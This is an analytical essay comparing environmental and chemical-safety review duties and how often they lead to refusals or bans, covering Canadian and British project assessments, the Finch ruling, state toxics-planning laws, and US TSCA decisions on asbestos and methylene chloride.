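Among the projects counted, the government refused only those that reviewers had found would cause significant adverse effects. Whether a project would cause such effects was the central question under the law then in force. If it would, the federal cabinet decided whether the effects were "justified in the circumstances". Reviewers found significant effects in 11 cases, and the cabinet approved eight of those projects anyway. The other three must be the three refusals in the table, because all 49 projects without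 such a finding were approved.

A finding of significant effects therefore raised the chance of refusal from zero to 27%. It worked a little like a finding of jeopardy under the American Endangered Species Act, except that the Canadian cabinet could override it with its own judgement, and usually did. The cabinet faced this choice only when reviewers found significant effects.

Assessors seldom make that finding elsewhere either. In assessment reports from seven countries, they describe few impacts as significant and overwhelmingly base that verdict on professional judgement, with little explanation of their reasoning. They also tend to call measures to reduce damage effective without showing why. Most projects may be harmless once developers have adjusted them, but the developer normally prepares the impact statement, as in Canada, and has an interest in calling an impact insignificant.

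### Changes to the Canadian process

Canada's sample is small partly because Parliament had ended most federal reviews. *The quiet cuts*, in Maclean's, reports that the legislation behind the 2012 system stopped 2,970 reviews, including 678 involving fossil fuels and 248 involving a pipeline. Many of the cancelled reviews were of small projects, so those that remained were probably of larger and more disputed projects than average. The refusal rate for all the earlier reviews would therefore likely have been below 5%.

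A new law replaced that system in 2019 and limited the first phase of each review to 180 days. Canada West Foundation's *Federal Impact Assessment Act Under Review* (2023) found that the federal agency had consistently met the limit, but that developers had spent an average of 332 days in the phase. The figures differ because the agency can suspend the time limit, and suspended days don't count toward it. By then the government had decided only one project under the new law, a gas export terminal called Cedar LNG. A deadline that the authority can suspend does little to force an approval or a refusal.

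The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada had 47 assessments under way in the third quarter of the 2025–26 financial year. Since 2025, Canada has also had a separate route for projects that the government considers to be in the national interest, which are listed first and assessed afterwards. Gibson (2025) describes the listed projects as "pre-approved". The government can remove a project from the list, but because the assessment comes after the main decision, it can mostly affect how the developer builds rather than whether the developer may build.

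Opponents can challenge a Canadian decision in court. *Access to Environmental Justice in Canadian environmental impact assessment* explains that judges there, like American judges, generally review the process and the reasons rather than whether the decision was wise.

### The reasons authorities give for refusing

Fonseca and Gibson analysed the review reports on five rejected projects in Canada and seven in Brazil to learn how officials justify a refusal. They also looked for the rules that reviewers had to follow. Reviewers in both countries relied on qualitative reasoning and recommended rejection because of significant damage to nature, the sensitivity of the location or the values of the local community. Fonseca and Gibson could not establish how much these recommendations influenced the final decisions, and they called for more transparency and rigour.

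These reasons do not explain why the 12 projects were refused while others were approved, though they sound sensible. To explain that, we would have to compare them with approved projects that did similar damage. The significant effects in Orenstein's 11 cases included harm to water, fish, caribou and Aboriginal rights, and eight of those projects went ahead. The phrase "justified in the circumstances" gives the cabinet no measure of how much harm is too much, so two governments could read the same report and lawfully reach opposite decisions.

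Brazil has some of the strongest assessment procedures in Latin America, yet Hochstetler (2017), in *Environmental impact assessment*, found that almost nobody was satisfied with them. Businesses and economic officials complained about the time and cost of licensing, while environmental and community activists thought assessments failed to protect the environment. Both complaints can be true, since a review can be slow and expensive and still end in approval.

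In South Africa, provincial authorities decide most applications, and critics had called the process a rubber stamp. *The contribution of EIA to decision making* tried to check this by collecting refusals from provincial departments and consultants. After 12 months of requests, it had 17 refusals. The authorities kept a database of approvals, but nobody kept one of refusals, and some provinces had never refused an application. With no total to divide by, the study could not calculate a refusal rate.

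Eight of the 17 applications were to build on or rezone vacant land, mostly for housing. The authorities objected to the location, the loss of plants and animals, conflict with local plans, or the lack of any good reason for the development. They turned down only one application on purely procedural grounds, which contradicts a common view that authorities refuse projects mainly because of deficient paperwork. The applications are weaker evidence of how often authorities refuse projects, because departments chose which files to release. The housing applications also suggest that many refused projects are ordinary local developments, which a planning office might have turned down without an environmental assessment.

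Public opposition does not seem to make refusal much more likely, at least in Chile. *Delayed and approved* (Huneeus, Toro and colleagues, 2021) matched 380 energy projects that entered review between 2012 and 2017 with records of protests against them. It found no statistically significant difference in approval rates between projects that drew protests and the rest, but reviews of the protested projects took significantly longer. Protesters may pick complicated projects that would have taken longer anyway. To test the result, the study also compared two small hydroelectric plants proposed in the territory of the Mapuche, an Indigenous people.

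### A British refusal that lasted eight months

The history of Jackdaw, a gas field in the British North Sea, shows that a single refusal may do little to settle whether a project goes ahead. To develop an offshore field, a company needs consent from the industry's regulator, now called the North Sea Transition Authority. The regulator can give consent only if the energy secretary agrees after considering an environmental assessment. The Offshore Petroleum Regulator for Environment and Decommissioning (OPRED) handles the assessment on the energy secretary's behalf.

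Shell's subsidiary BG International submitted its environmental statement for Jackdaw on 6 May 2021. OPRED invited public comments and asked the company for more information in June. OPRED decided against the project on 28 September, and a week later its *Notice Under Regulation 14(5)* (2021) informed the company that the minister refused to agree to the grant of consent.

On 14 October, nine days after the refusal letter, the minister asked for further information, according to OPRED's official record, *Jackdaw Field Development*. The company replied in February 2022 with a further environmental statement, and the public had another month to comment. On 27 May 2022 OPRED agreed to the project on the minister's behalf. In OPRED's *Regulation 14(3) Secretary of State Decision* (2022), the official responsible concluded that Jackdaw would have no significant effects on the environment, and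 attached conditions.

The refusal therefore worked as a demand for a better application. Politics had also changed, because Russia had invaded Ukraine in February and European governments were looking for gas elsewhere. It is hard to tell whether the company's new material or the shortage of gas did more to change the decision. A researcher who counted decisions in 2021 would have recorded a refusal, although the project itself had been approved by the following year.

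### The Finch ruling

OPRED was able to conclude that a gas field would have no significant effects because it counted the emissions from extracting the gas but not those from burning it, which was normal practice in Britain. Burning accounts for 80–95% of a fossil fuel project's total emissions, according to research cited in *Integrating climate considerations into environmental impact assessments* (Bradeen, Bookman and Chan, 2026).

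In June 2024 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Surrey County Council had acted unlawfully by allowing a company to drill for oil at Horse Hill without assessing the emissions from burning the oil. Sarah Finch, a local campaigner, had sued the council. In *Finch v Surrey County Council*, the court held by three votes to two that the council had to assess these emissions because extracting the oil would inevitably lead to its being burned. The council could still approve the wells after assessing them.

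Bradeen and colleagues examined 20 large economies in Latin America and Asia, including Brazil and Chile, and found that very few expressly require developers to assess emissions from burning the fuel they extract. Seven of the 20 require no assessment of a project's effect on the climate.

*Finch* is useful evidence on whether a duty to consider leads to bans, because judges widened the duty without a new vote in Parliament. But two weeks later Labour replaced the Conservatives in government, having promised in its manifesto to issue no licences to explore new oil and gas fields. That promise amounts to a partial ban, and it did not result from an assessment. Decisions after *Finch* therefore reflect the change of government as well as the wider duty.

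### The end of the Whitehaven coal mine

The Whitehaven mine in Cumbria would have been Britain's first new coal mine in 30 years. West Cumbria Mining applied for planning permission in May 2017. It planned to extract over 60 million tonnes of coal for steelmaking between 2025 and 2049, according to the High Court (2024). In 2021 the government took the decision away from the county council, and in December 2022 the minister responsible, Michael Gove, approved the mine.

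Friends of the Earth and a local climate group sued. After *Finch*, the new government accepted that the permission was unlawful, according to *Coal Mining* by Leigh Day, the law firm that represented Friends of the Earth. The mining company continued to defend the permission alone and lost in September 2024.

The company had argued that its coal would add nothing to global emissions, because each tonne from Cumbria would replace a tonne mined elsewhere. Landmark Chambers' *High Court quashes Whitehaven coal mine permission* reports that the court found the minister's treatment of this argument inconsistent and irrational. The ruling stopped officials from easily getting around *Finch* by counting all the emissions from burning a new mine's coal and then subtracting them again on the assumption that the mine displaces an equal amount of coal.

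The government had to decide the application again, but never did. Days after the judgment, Britain's coal authority refused the company the licences it needed to mine underground, according to City AM's *Planning application for Cumbria coal mine dropped after legal setbacks*. The planning ministry wrote to the company about the new decision, got no answer and extended the deadline by two weeks. *Firm behind controversial Whitehaven coalmine withdraws planning application* (2025) reports that the company then withdrew the application in a letter of 31 March 2025.

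So the project ended without a refusal of planning permission. *Finch* was partly responsible because it removed an approval the company already held. But the company could not have mined without the licences either, and the government had declined to defend the mine in court. The wider duty was probably necessary to stop Whitehaven when it did, but it may not have been enough without the other obstacles.

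### Jackdaw approved again, Rosebank undecided

Greenpeace and Uplift, a group that campaigns against North Sea drilling, used *Finch* to challenge the approvals of Jackdaw and of Rosebank, Britain's largest undeveloped oil field. The Conservative government had approved Rosebank in 2023. In January 2025 the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court, ruled that both approvals were unlawful because the assessments had ignored the emissions from burning the fuel (*Petitions by Greenpeace Limited and Uplift for judicial review*, 2025).

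The court cancelled the approvals but suspended the cancellation while the minister decided again, as OPRED's *Notice Under Regulation 12(1)* (2025) notes for Jackdaw. In the meantime, the companies could continue building but could not start producing. By October 2025, according to Shell, Jackdaw's pipeline was in place, its platform was complete, and drilling was well advanced.

Meanwhile, OPRED asked the company for more information three times and held two more public consultations. In October 2026 the energy secretary, Miatta Fahnbulleh, approved Jackdaw. In a statement carried in Oil and Gas Online's *Jackdaw Gas Field Gets Green Light* (2026), the government presented the field as a source of secure energy and jobs. Fahnbulleh had considered the emissions from burning the gas, as *Finch* requires, and concluded that they would not stop Britain from meeting its legal limits on carbon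 emissions. She added that Jackdaw would help reduce imports of fuels with higher emissions, a more modest version of the argument that had failed at Whitehaven.

The circumstances favoured approval. gCaptain's *UK Approves Long-delayed Jackdaw Gas Field on Energy Security Grounds* (2026) reports that a war involving Iran had driven up energy prices, and that Jackdaw at its peak could meet just under 4% of Britain's daily gas demand. The field was also almost finished, which would have made refusal awkward. At Whitehaven nobody had begun to dig, so the government would have wasted much less by dropping the project.

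Production began in November, according to Federalna's *Odluka o razvoju najvećeg nerazvijenog naftnog polja u Britaniji odgođena* (2026), a Bosnian news report. The wider duty therefore delayed Jackdaw but did not stop it. Jackdaw could not have produced gas before its platform was complete in October 2025, so unless the court's ruling also slowed construction, the second review delayed production by at most about 13 months, less than the 21 months between the ruling and the new approval.

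The British government has still not decided whether to approve the Rosebank oilfield. Ithaca Energy, which owns a fifth of the field, expected approval by the end of 2026 and first oil in the first half of 2027 (MarineLink's *British Government Approval for Rosebank Oilfield Expected by End of Year* (2026)). On 3 December the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said only that a decision would come "soon" (PoliticsHome's *Government Taking "Extra Time" To Get Rosebank Decision Right, Says PM* (2026)). Politicians on both sides now expect it in 2027 (IBTimes UK's *Rosebank Oil Field Decision Faces 2027 Delay As Labour Split Deepens* (2026)).

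The government attributes the delay to procedure. Rosebank drew six times as many consultation responses as Jackdaw, and officials have to consider them all, according to Grenada Chronicle's *Why is the UK delaying a decision on Rosebank oil until 2027?* (2026). Critics think Burnham wants to avoid a fight within the Labour Party. Nearly 100 Labour MPs have urged Fahnbulleh to reject the field, while other Labour MPs, unions and the industry want her to approve it. Both explanations are plausible, and the duty to consider every response makes them hard to tell apart, because a minister who wants to postpone a difficult choice can cite the responses still to be read.

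Fahnbulleh has pointed out that Jackdaw's gas goes mainly to British homes and businesses, while Rosebank would mostly produce oil for export. That difference would give her a reason to refuse Rosebank after approving Jackdaw, but *Finch* does not oblige her to act on it. If she refuses, pressure from her own party will probably have mattered more than the assessment. But without the court's ruling, the 2023 approval would still stand and she would have no decision to make.

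## Planning duties for toxic chemicals in American states

The duties examined so far fall on public authorities, which have to consider whether someone else's project, such as a dam or gas field, should go ahead. In 1989 Massachusetts imposed a similar duty on companies. Its Toxics Use Reduction Act requires factories to measure their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce it, but not to carry out the plan. By the early 1990s, 14 states had planning laws of this kind. Researchers could therefore compare firms that had to deliberate with similar firms that did not, a comparison they lack for impact assessment.

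### What a Massachusetts factory has to do

The Act applies to plants, mostly in manufacturing, that have at least ten full-time employees and use more than a set amount of a listed chemical. The threshold is usually 10,000 or 25,000 pounds a year, but 1,000 pounds or less for the most hazardous chemicals. Each year a plant reports how much of each chemical it used, shipped in its products, turned into waste and released.

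Every two years the plant also writes a plan. The statute, Massachusetts General Court's *Toxics use reduction plans*, requires the plant to evaluate technologies and procedures that might reduce its use of each chemical, then list the ones it intends to adopt, with their costs, expected savings and a timetable. Six months before the plan is due, the plant must ask all its employees for suggestions. A state-certified planner approves the plan, which stays at the plant. The state receives a summary and audits several plans a year.

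A plant can therefore examine every alternative, adopt none of them and still obey the law. Many plants do adopt some, according to the Massachusetts Department of Environmental Protection's *Reporting Year 2024 Toxics Use Reduction Information Release* (2026). The fees plants pay fund free, confidential technical advice for them and a university institute that tests safer substitutes and awards grants.

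The duty lightens over time. After one plan and two updates, a plant may alternate its toxics plans with plans to conserve resources such as energy or water. The Massachusetts General Court's *Bill H.998*, introduced in the current session, would require toxics plans at most once every six years.

### Why reported chemical use fell

The department calls the programme "a resounding success". Plants reported using 1.2 billion pounds of toxic chemicals in 1990 and 561 million in 2024, while their on-site releases fell from 21 million pounds to 1.8 million. But the state changed the list of chemicals and the thresholds several times during that period. In 2007, the number of chemical reports dropped by about a quarter when the state raised the threshold for some chemicals. For a fairer comparison, the department follows a fixed group of chemicals and industries from 2007 and adjusts for production,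 which it estimates grew by 63%.

| Measure, 2007–2024 | Change in reported quantity | Change adjusted for production |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals used | −53% | −71% |
| Waste generated | −33% | −59% |
| Chemicals shipped in products | −16% | −49% |
| Releases on site | −74% | −84% |
| Waste sent elsewhere | +6% | −35% |

The adjusted figures, which the department puts in its summary, estimate how much less of a chemical a plant needs for the same output. They are a reasonable measure of the plants' efforts. But a plant's neighbours are exposed to the actual quantity it releases, so the unadjusted figures matter more to them.

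One closure explains much of the 53% fall in reported use. Styrolution, a plastics manufacturer that accounted for over a quarter of all reported use in 2007, stopped operating in the state in 2014. Excluding Styrolution, use fell by at most 37%.

Plants can also drop out of the data without closing. Of the 26 that stopped reporting in 2024, nine had closed and 13 had reduced their use below the threshold. Some of those reductions may be large, but a plant that cuts its use from 10,500 pounds to 9,500 also disappears from the totals. In the worst case, this effect accounted for roughly 40% of the decline in releases that Massachusetts plants reported in the Act's early years.

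Releases were falling elsewhere too. A 1986 federal law made large plants across the country publish data on their toxic releases, and the reported total fell by 45% between 1988 and 1995, although most states had no planning law.

Results also varied greatly by chemical. In 2008 the state lowered the threshold for trichloroethylene, a degreasing solvent, to 1,000 pounds. Reported use fell by 55% in the next eight years and by 94% by 2024. The state made the same change for hydrogen fluoride in 2016, and its use fell by only 16% in eight years. Plants had the same duty to plan for both chemicals, so the difference probably depends on how easily they could replace each one.

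### Bennear's comparison of states

Lori Snyder Bennear, an economist at Duke University, avoided several of these problems by comparing plants in the 14 states with similar plants that had no duty to plan. Coglianese and Nash report in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that plants with a planning duty reduced their toxic releases by nearly 60,000 pounds (27 tonnes) more than the others.

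This is one of the few quasi-experimental tests of whether a duty to deliberate changes behaviour. Plants were not randomly assigned to states, but those without a planning duty show roughly what would have happened at the other plants without one. Anything that affected the whole country, such as the federal disclosure law or a rise in the price of solvents, should have affected both groups, so it cancels out when they are compared.

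Bennear's estimated average reduction of 60,000 pounds per plant is large. In 1990 the average plant reporting in Massachusetts released only about 31,000 pounds on site. Both figures can be right if plants in other states were bigger, or if Bennear's total includes waste that plants sent elsewhere. A few very large plants can dominate an average measured in pounds, so a typical plant may have cut far less than 60,000.

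The main weakness of this evidence is that states chose whether to pass these laws, so public concern about pollution may have produced both the laws and the cuts. There is some evidence of this. Across 40 states, plants were more likely to cut their releases between 1991 and 1997 in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. After allowing for membership, the strength of a state's pollution-prevention policy made no clear difference.

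The data may also exaggerate the effect. Plants estimate their own releases, and in Massachusetts a plant that drops below the threshold for a chemical no longer has to plan for it. This gives plants an extra reason to drop just below the threshold, where their remaining releases no longer appear in the data. Pounds are a poor measure of danger too, since a plant could replace a large amount of a mild chemical with a small amount of a very toxic one.

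The 60,000-pound figure also does not show whether the effect lasted. There is reason to expect it to fade, because a plant will probably find its cheapest savings in its first plan or two. Massachusetts seems to accept this, since it lets experienced plants plan for energy or water instead.

*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* compared states that adopted pollution-prevention programmes at different times and with different contents. Programmes that lowered firms' costs reduced releases. Those that increased monitoring had mixed effects on reported releases, which could rise simply because regulators could better check the figures. In Massachusetts, the free advice and grants may therefore have contributed as much as the planning did.

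The evidence suggests that planning laws reduced releases, but it's uncertain by how much. Bennear's comparison is better evidence than the Massachusetts totals, but it can't separate the effect of the duty to plan from the effects of the public concern and practical help that often came with it.

### When a duty to plan should work

Scholars call this approach management-based regulation. It requires firms to study their own risks and plan how to reduce them, whereas regulators usually either prescribe a technology, such as a filter, or limit a result, such as emissions. Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), expect it to suit industries whose firms differ too much for one technology, and problems whose results a regulator can't easily measure.

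Chemical accidents are rare and often result from several things going wrong inside a plant at once, so a regulator learns little by measuring last year's accidents. Federal rules therefore require plants that hold large quantities of hazardous chemicals to assess the risks and adopt procedures to prevent accidents. Food regulators similarly require makers of juice, seafood and meat to identify and control sources of contamination.

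Coglianese and Nash explain why a firm might act on a plan it is free to ignore. Looking for savings takes managers time and money, so a firm may overlook changes that would both reduce pollution and raise profits. Once the law requires the firm to look, it has a financial reason to adopt the profitable changes it finds.

This explanation also implies a limit, since planning gives a firm no new reason to adopt changes that lose money. Many participants at the workshop that Coglianese and Nash summarise thought the largest environmental improvements needed heavy investment or a different business strategy, and doubted that planning alone would lead firms to make such changes. Giving up a profitable product is a still larger sacrifice. A duty to plan is therefore a plausible way to get firms to use less of a chemical, but not to get them to drop a profitable product.

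Firms can also claim credit for improvements they had already made. In 1998 the federal Environmental Protection Agency started a voluntary programme for metal finishers, and about 300 participating firms showed reductions compared with 1992. The legal scholar Jason Scott Johnston found that many of the improvements had come before the programme began and that its own effect was limited at best.

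### California's requirement to analyse alternatives

Under California's Safer Consumer Products programme, which began in 2013, the state's Department of Toxic Substances Control (DTSC) lists a type of product together with a harmful chemical in it. The manufacturer must then remove the chemical, withdraw the product from California or analyse the alternatives (DTSC 2019). After an analysis, DTSC may respond with anything from no action to a prohibition, according to a summary of the law on the bill-tracking site LegiPlex.

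Spray polyurethane foam, an insulation, shows how long this can take. It contains a chemical that can cause asthma in people who apply it. DTSC put the foam on its draft list in March 2014 and formally proposed the listing three years later, according to the trade newsletter item *California Department of Toxic Substances Control (DTSC)* (2017). DTSC announced its decision to list the foam in May 2018. The consultancy Gradient wrote the analysis of alternatives for 17 manufacturers. DTSC had approved the analysis by March 2021, according to Gradient's *The California Department of Toxic Substances Control Approves the Spray Polyurethane Foam* (2021).

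DTSC's *Notice of Proposed Determination* (2023) proposed that manufacturers inform users, require training before selling the foam and together spend $8 million on grants for research into safer alternatives, but it did not propose a ban. DTSC's *Safer Consumer Products Program Joint Legislative Hearing Factsheet 2026* (2026) records that the department issued its responses, the programme's first, in the financial year 2025–26, more than 11 years after the draft list.

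By October 2026 DTSC had listed ten products but had not completed a ban. It argues that listing alone changes the market, and estimates that listing paint strippers containing methylene chloride reduced use of that solvent in California by up to 1.3 million pounds a year. Some effect is plausible, because changing a product or no longer selling it in the state may be cheaper for a manufacturer than paying for an analysis. Like the withdrawals from environmental review, such decisions would not appear in a count of bans. But DTSC's figure is an upper estimate with no comparison group, and federal regulators banned the sale of these paint strippers to consumers in 2019, soon after California listed them.

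In 2022 the legislature allowed DTSC to rely on existing studies and skip the manufacturers' analysis. Beveridge & Diamond's *California DTSC Proposes Ban on Cleaning Products Containing Hydrofluoric Acid* (2026) describes the first use of this power, a ban that DTSC proposed in June 2026 on products including rust removers and wheel cleaners. The acid can cause permanent injury or death. DTSC expects the ban to take effect in mid- to late 2027.

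The department proposed a ban in the first case where it did not have to wait for firms to study alternatives. The acid's unusual danger may be a bigger reason for this than the new procedure. Recent legislation also let the programme double its scientific staff, which should speed up all its work. Still, the old procedure rewarded firms for delay, because their products stayed on sale while they studied alternatives.

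### Washington's deadlines

Washington State's Safer Products law requires a public agency, the Department of Ecology, to decide by set dates what to do about a chemical in each type of product. Depending on whether safer alternatives are available, the department may restrict the chemical, require manufacturers to report its use or take no action, so it can meet the deadline without imposing a ban.

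In 2022 Washington's legislature told the state's Department of Ecology to settle its rules on certain products containing PFAS by December 2025. PFAS are a large family of long-lasting chemicals that repel water and grease. The department proposed its rule in June 2025 and adopted it on 20 November. The department's *Safer Products Restrictions and Reporting* lists restrictions on adding PFAS to three categories of product: clothing and accessories, car washes, and cleaning products. Manufacturers in nine other categories, including footwear, cookware and ski wax, only have to report that they use PFAS.

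Washington's department produced three restrictions in about three and a half years, in addition to those in an earlier rule from 2023, while California's programme had completed none in 13 years. The two states' laws differ in more than their deadlines, because Washington's department can decide without waiting for manufacturers to submit an analysis. A deadline that bound only DTSC, California's agency, might have achieved little while manufacturers were still working on their analyses.

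Washington's restrictions also shift part of the burden of proof to manufacturers. If a test finds more than a set amount of fluorine in a product, the state presumes that the manufacturer added PFAS unless the manufacturer provides credible evidence that it did not. Global ELR's *Washington State's Amended PFAS Rule Restricts New Product Categories* (2026) objects that the test will flag products that contain seemingly harmless inorganic fluorine compounds but no PFAS, and that complex supply chains make the evidence hard to collect.

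Campaigners think the department restricted too little. Toxic-Free Future's *Washington adopts new PFAS protections to safeguard public health and prevent pollution* points out that six states already ban PFAS in cookware, and takes this as a sign that safer products are available. The department met its deadline for cookware by requiring reports and postponing the decision on a ban. It will reconsider the nine reporting-only categories and could complete restrictions on them in 2028, according to Fibre2Fashion's *Washington state expands PFAS restrictions to apparel & accessories*.

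## United States chemical law before and after 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) is the federal law that governs industrial chemicals in the United States, including solvents, flame retardants and asbestos, but not pesticides, medicines or food. In June 2016 Congress rewrote the part that deals with dangerous chemicals already on the market. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has enforced both versions, often against the same substances, so TSCA is one of the better tests of what changing the wording of a duty can do.

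EPA restricted five existing chemicals in the Act's first 40 years. It restricted ten between the 2016 amendments and the end of 2024. A court has since struck down one of those ten rules, and EPA is revising others.

### The original "unreasonable risk" test

The 1976 Act required EPA to regulate a chemical if it had reason to conclude that the chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment. The Act did not define the term, and in practice EPA weighed how likely and how serious the harm was against the cost of regulation and the usefulness of the chemical. A solvent that killed a few workers a year could therefore fall short of an "unreasonable risk" if replacing it was expensive enough.

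Once EPA made the finding, it could ban the chemical entirely, limit its quantities or uses, or require warning labels or record-keeping. But it had to use the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately.

The old law already had a trigger, but it didn't require EPA to look for unreasonable risks and set no general deadline for deciding. About 62,000 chemicals were on the market when EPA drew up its first inventory, and they stayed on sale unless EPA acted. EPA also struggled to get the facts it needed. To make a company test a chemical, it usually had to show that the chemical might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it.

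### How a duty to consider lesser measures defeated the asbestos ban

Asbestos should have been easy to ban, because few industrial materials have stronger evidence against them. It causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and abdomen. EPA began work on a ban in 1979. Its expert panel reviewed more than 100 studies, and the agency held 22 days of hearings and received 13,000 pages of comments. In July 1989 it banned almost all asbestos products, in stages ending in the mid-1990s. EPA estimated that over 13 years the ban would save 148 to 202 lives and cost $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per life.

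Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, vacated most of the ban. The judges objected to how EPA had chosen a ban over the other options on the list, but they did not dispute that asbestos is dangerous.

Since a ban is the most burdensome measure, EPA had to show that no milder measure would be enough. But it had mainly compared a ban to having no further regulation. The court said EPA should have started with the mildest measure, worked out its costs and benefits, and moved up to the next only if the remaining risk was unreasonable. A label might be enough for one product, and an exposure limit for another.

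The court also wanted EPA to do this analysis for each product, and some of the bans then looked very expensive. By EPA's own figures, banning asbestos pipe would save three lives at a cost of $128 million to $227 million, and banning asbestos shingles would save about a third of one life for $23 million to $34 million. The average cost per life saved had looked reasonable for the whole rule because most of the lives would be saved by banning asbestos brakes.

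Manufacturers had argued that cars with asbestos-free brakes might stop less well and crash more often. The court held that EPA had to weigh that danger and the possibility that some asbestos substitutes also cause cancer. Finally, it told EPA to discount lives saved in the future, as the agency had done with future costs, which reduced the estimated benefits.

Some of these demands were sensible. A ban on asbestos brakes is a bad rule if it causes more deaths on the road than it prevents in workshops, and money spent on replacing pipe could probably save more lives elsewhere. But the ruling also left EPA with an enormous amount of work. The 1989 rule covered more than 20 kinds of product, and for each one EPA would have needed to estimate the cost of every measure short of a ban, and of combinations of them, using data that the manufacturers held. The court also refused to give much weight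 to lives saved after the 13 years, although asbestos cancers typically appear decades after exposure.

The duty to consider therefore worked against the ban, because under the old TSCA the makers of a chemical could sue over a gap in the agency's study of milder measures. Opponents of a dam can use NEPA in the same way, by suing over a gap in the study of "no action". In both cases, a heavier duty to consider helps the party that wants to stop the agency.

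The ruling left in place a ban on new uses of asbestos and on a few products that nobody was making any more. The government did not take the case to the Supreme Court.

### Five chemicals in 40 years

GAO, the congressional auditor, counted five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals that EPA had restricted under this part of the Act. They were PCBs (used in electrical equipment), chlorofluorocarbons in aerosol cans, dioxin in certain wastes, asbestos, and hexavalent chromium in buildings' cooling towers. Congress had ordered the PCB restrictions. EPA restricted all five before the 1991 ruling and completed no further restrictions in the 25 years between the ruling and the 2016 amendments.

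The count leaves out chemicals that companies gave up under pressure. In 2000, after discussions with EPA, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS, a long-lasting chemical used in stain repellents. In 2006 EPA persuaded eight companies to phase out a related chemical, PFOA, by 2015. The old Act was therefore of some use, but after 1991 a company that refused to cooperate had little reason to fear a ban.

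### The trigger and deadlines of 2016

The 2016 amendments passed the House of Representatives by 403 to 12. The chemical industry supported them, partly because federal decisions would override many state rules. This broad support helps in judging whether the law itself led to bans, because it makes the law less likely than most to reflect a wave of public demand for them.

EPA now works through existing chemicals in three steps. It first decides, within a year, whether a chemical is a high priority. If so, it must evaluate the chemical's risks within three years, or three and a half with an extension. The evaluation covers the chemical's "conditions of use", which are the ways people make, use and dispose of it. EPA may not consider costs at this stage, so it can no longer find a risk reasonable on the grounds that the chemical is hard to replace.

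If EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it must propose a rule within one year and complete it within two, although it can extend these deadlines by up to two years in total. The rule must restrict the chemical enough that it no longer poses that risk. EPA considers costs at this stage, but only when choosing among measures that would achieve this. Congress deleted the words "least burdensome", and EPA now has to compare its chosen measure with at least one main alternative instead of every milder one.

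The new trigger requires EPA to remove the risk, but not necessarily by banning the chemical. If gloves, ventilation and an exposure limit would make a solvent safe enough, EPA may allow its use. It may also temporarily exempt a critical use that has no safer alternative, subject to conditions.

Congress gave EPA 180 days to start evaluating its first ten chemicals. The ten, all listed in State attorneys general (2023), include asbestos and four solvents: methylene chloride, trichloroethylene, perchloroethylene and carbon tetrachloride. For some chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things, Congress ordered restrictions within about four and a half years and did not require a risk evaluation.

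Congress also changed the default for new chemicals. Before 2016, a company could start making a new chemical if EPA had not objected within 90 days. Since then, companies have had to wait for EPA to make a decision on the chemical's safety.

Citizens can petition EPA to regulate a chemical and sue if it refuses, and a court can then make the finding of unreasonable risk itself. In 2024 a federal judge in California found that adding fluoride to drinking water posed an unreasonable risk and ordered EPA to respond. An appeals court cancelled the order in May 2026 without deciding whether fluoride is dangerous, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water*.

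### The 2024 bans and their exemptions

EPA finished evaluating the ten chemicals between June 2020 and January 2021 and found that each posed an unreasonable risk in at least some uses. In 2024 it issued final rules for five of them.

| Chemical | Uses with unreasonable risk, 2020 findings | What the 2024 rule did | Main exceptions | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrysotile asbestos | 16 of 32 | Banned the remaining uses | Up to 12 years for some chlorine plants | In force |
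| Methylene chloride | 47 of 53 | Banned 40 uses | 13 uses allowed with controls | Vacated |
| Trichloroethylene | 52 of 54 | Banned all uses | Longer periods for several industrial uses | Most bans in force, conditions on exempted uses postponed |
| Perchloroethylene | 59 of 61 | Banned all consumer and many commercial and industrial uses | Ten years for dry cleaners, controls for other uses | Some dates postponed, EPA revising the rule |
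| Carbon tetrachloride | 13 of 15 | Set workplace controls and banned some uses that had already ended | Most current uses continue | Some dates postponed, EPA revising the rule |

EPA's rules show how much choice the agency has after it finds unreasonable risk. Carbon tetrachloride is used mostly as a raw material for other chemicals. EPA found unreasonable risk in nearly all of its uses but dealt with them mainly through workplace controls. The agency went furthest with trichloroethylene, banning every use. AIHA's *EPA's TCE Requirements Postponed Again* (2025) explains that exemptions still let several industrial uses continue for longer if companies limited workers' exposure.

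### The end of the methylene chloride rule

Methylene chloride is used to strip paint, remove grease and make refrigerants. Its fumes can kill within minutes in a closed room. By EPA's count, at least 88 people have died from it in the United States since 1980, mostly workers stripping paint or refinishing bathtubs.

On 15 September 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which had also vacated the asbestos ban in 1991, vacated the methylene chloride rule in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*. The judges concluded that "errors of law occurred and substantial evidence did not support EPA's decision" (quoted in Bergeson, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*, 2026). They also rejected a petition from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that wanted a stricter rule.

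The dispute began when EPA changed how it stated its findings on methylene chloride. In 2020, it judged 53 uses separately and found that 47 posed an unreasonable risk and six did not. In 2022, it replaced these with a single finding that the chemical as a whole posed an unreasonable risk. The court held that the Act requires a finding for each use. Jones (2026), in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, explains that EPA must therefore connect its evidence of risk to each use it wants to restrict.

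The court also rejected EPA's assumption that workers wear no protective equipment. This assumption raises the estimated exposure, which makes it easier to find a risk and justify a ban. EPA made it because some workers have no legal right to protective equipment, some employers ignore the rules, and some of the people killed by methylene chloride had been trained and equipped. But the judges found that the assumption lacked enough evidence and conflicted with EPA's past practice and with workplace standards.

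For the 13 uses it allowed, EPA had limited workers' eight-hour average exposure to 2 parts per million, compared with the long-standing workplace limit of 25. Jones reports that the court doubted whether EPA had shown why the lower limit was necessary.

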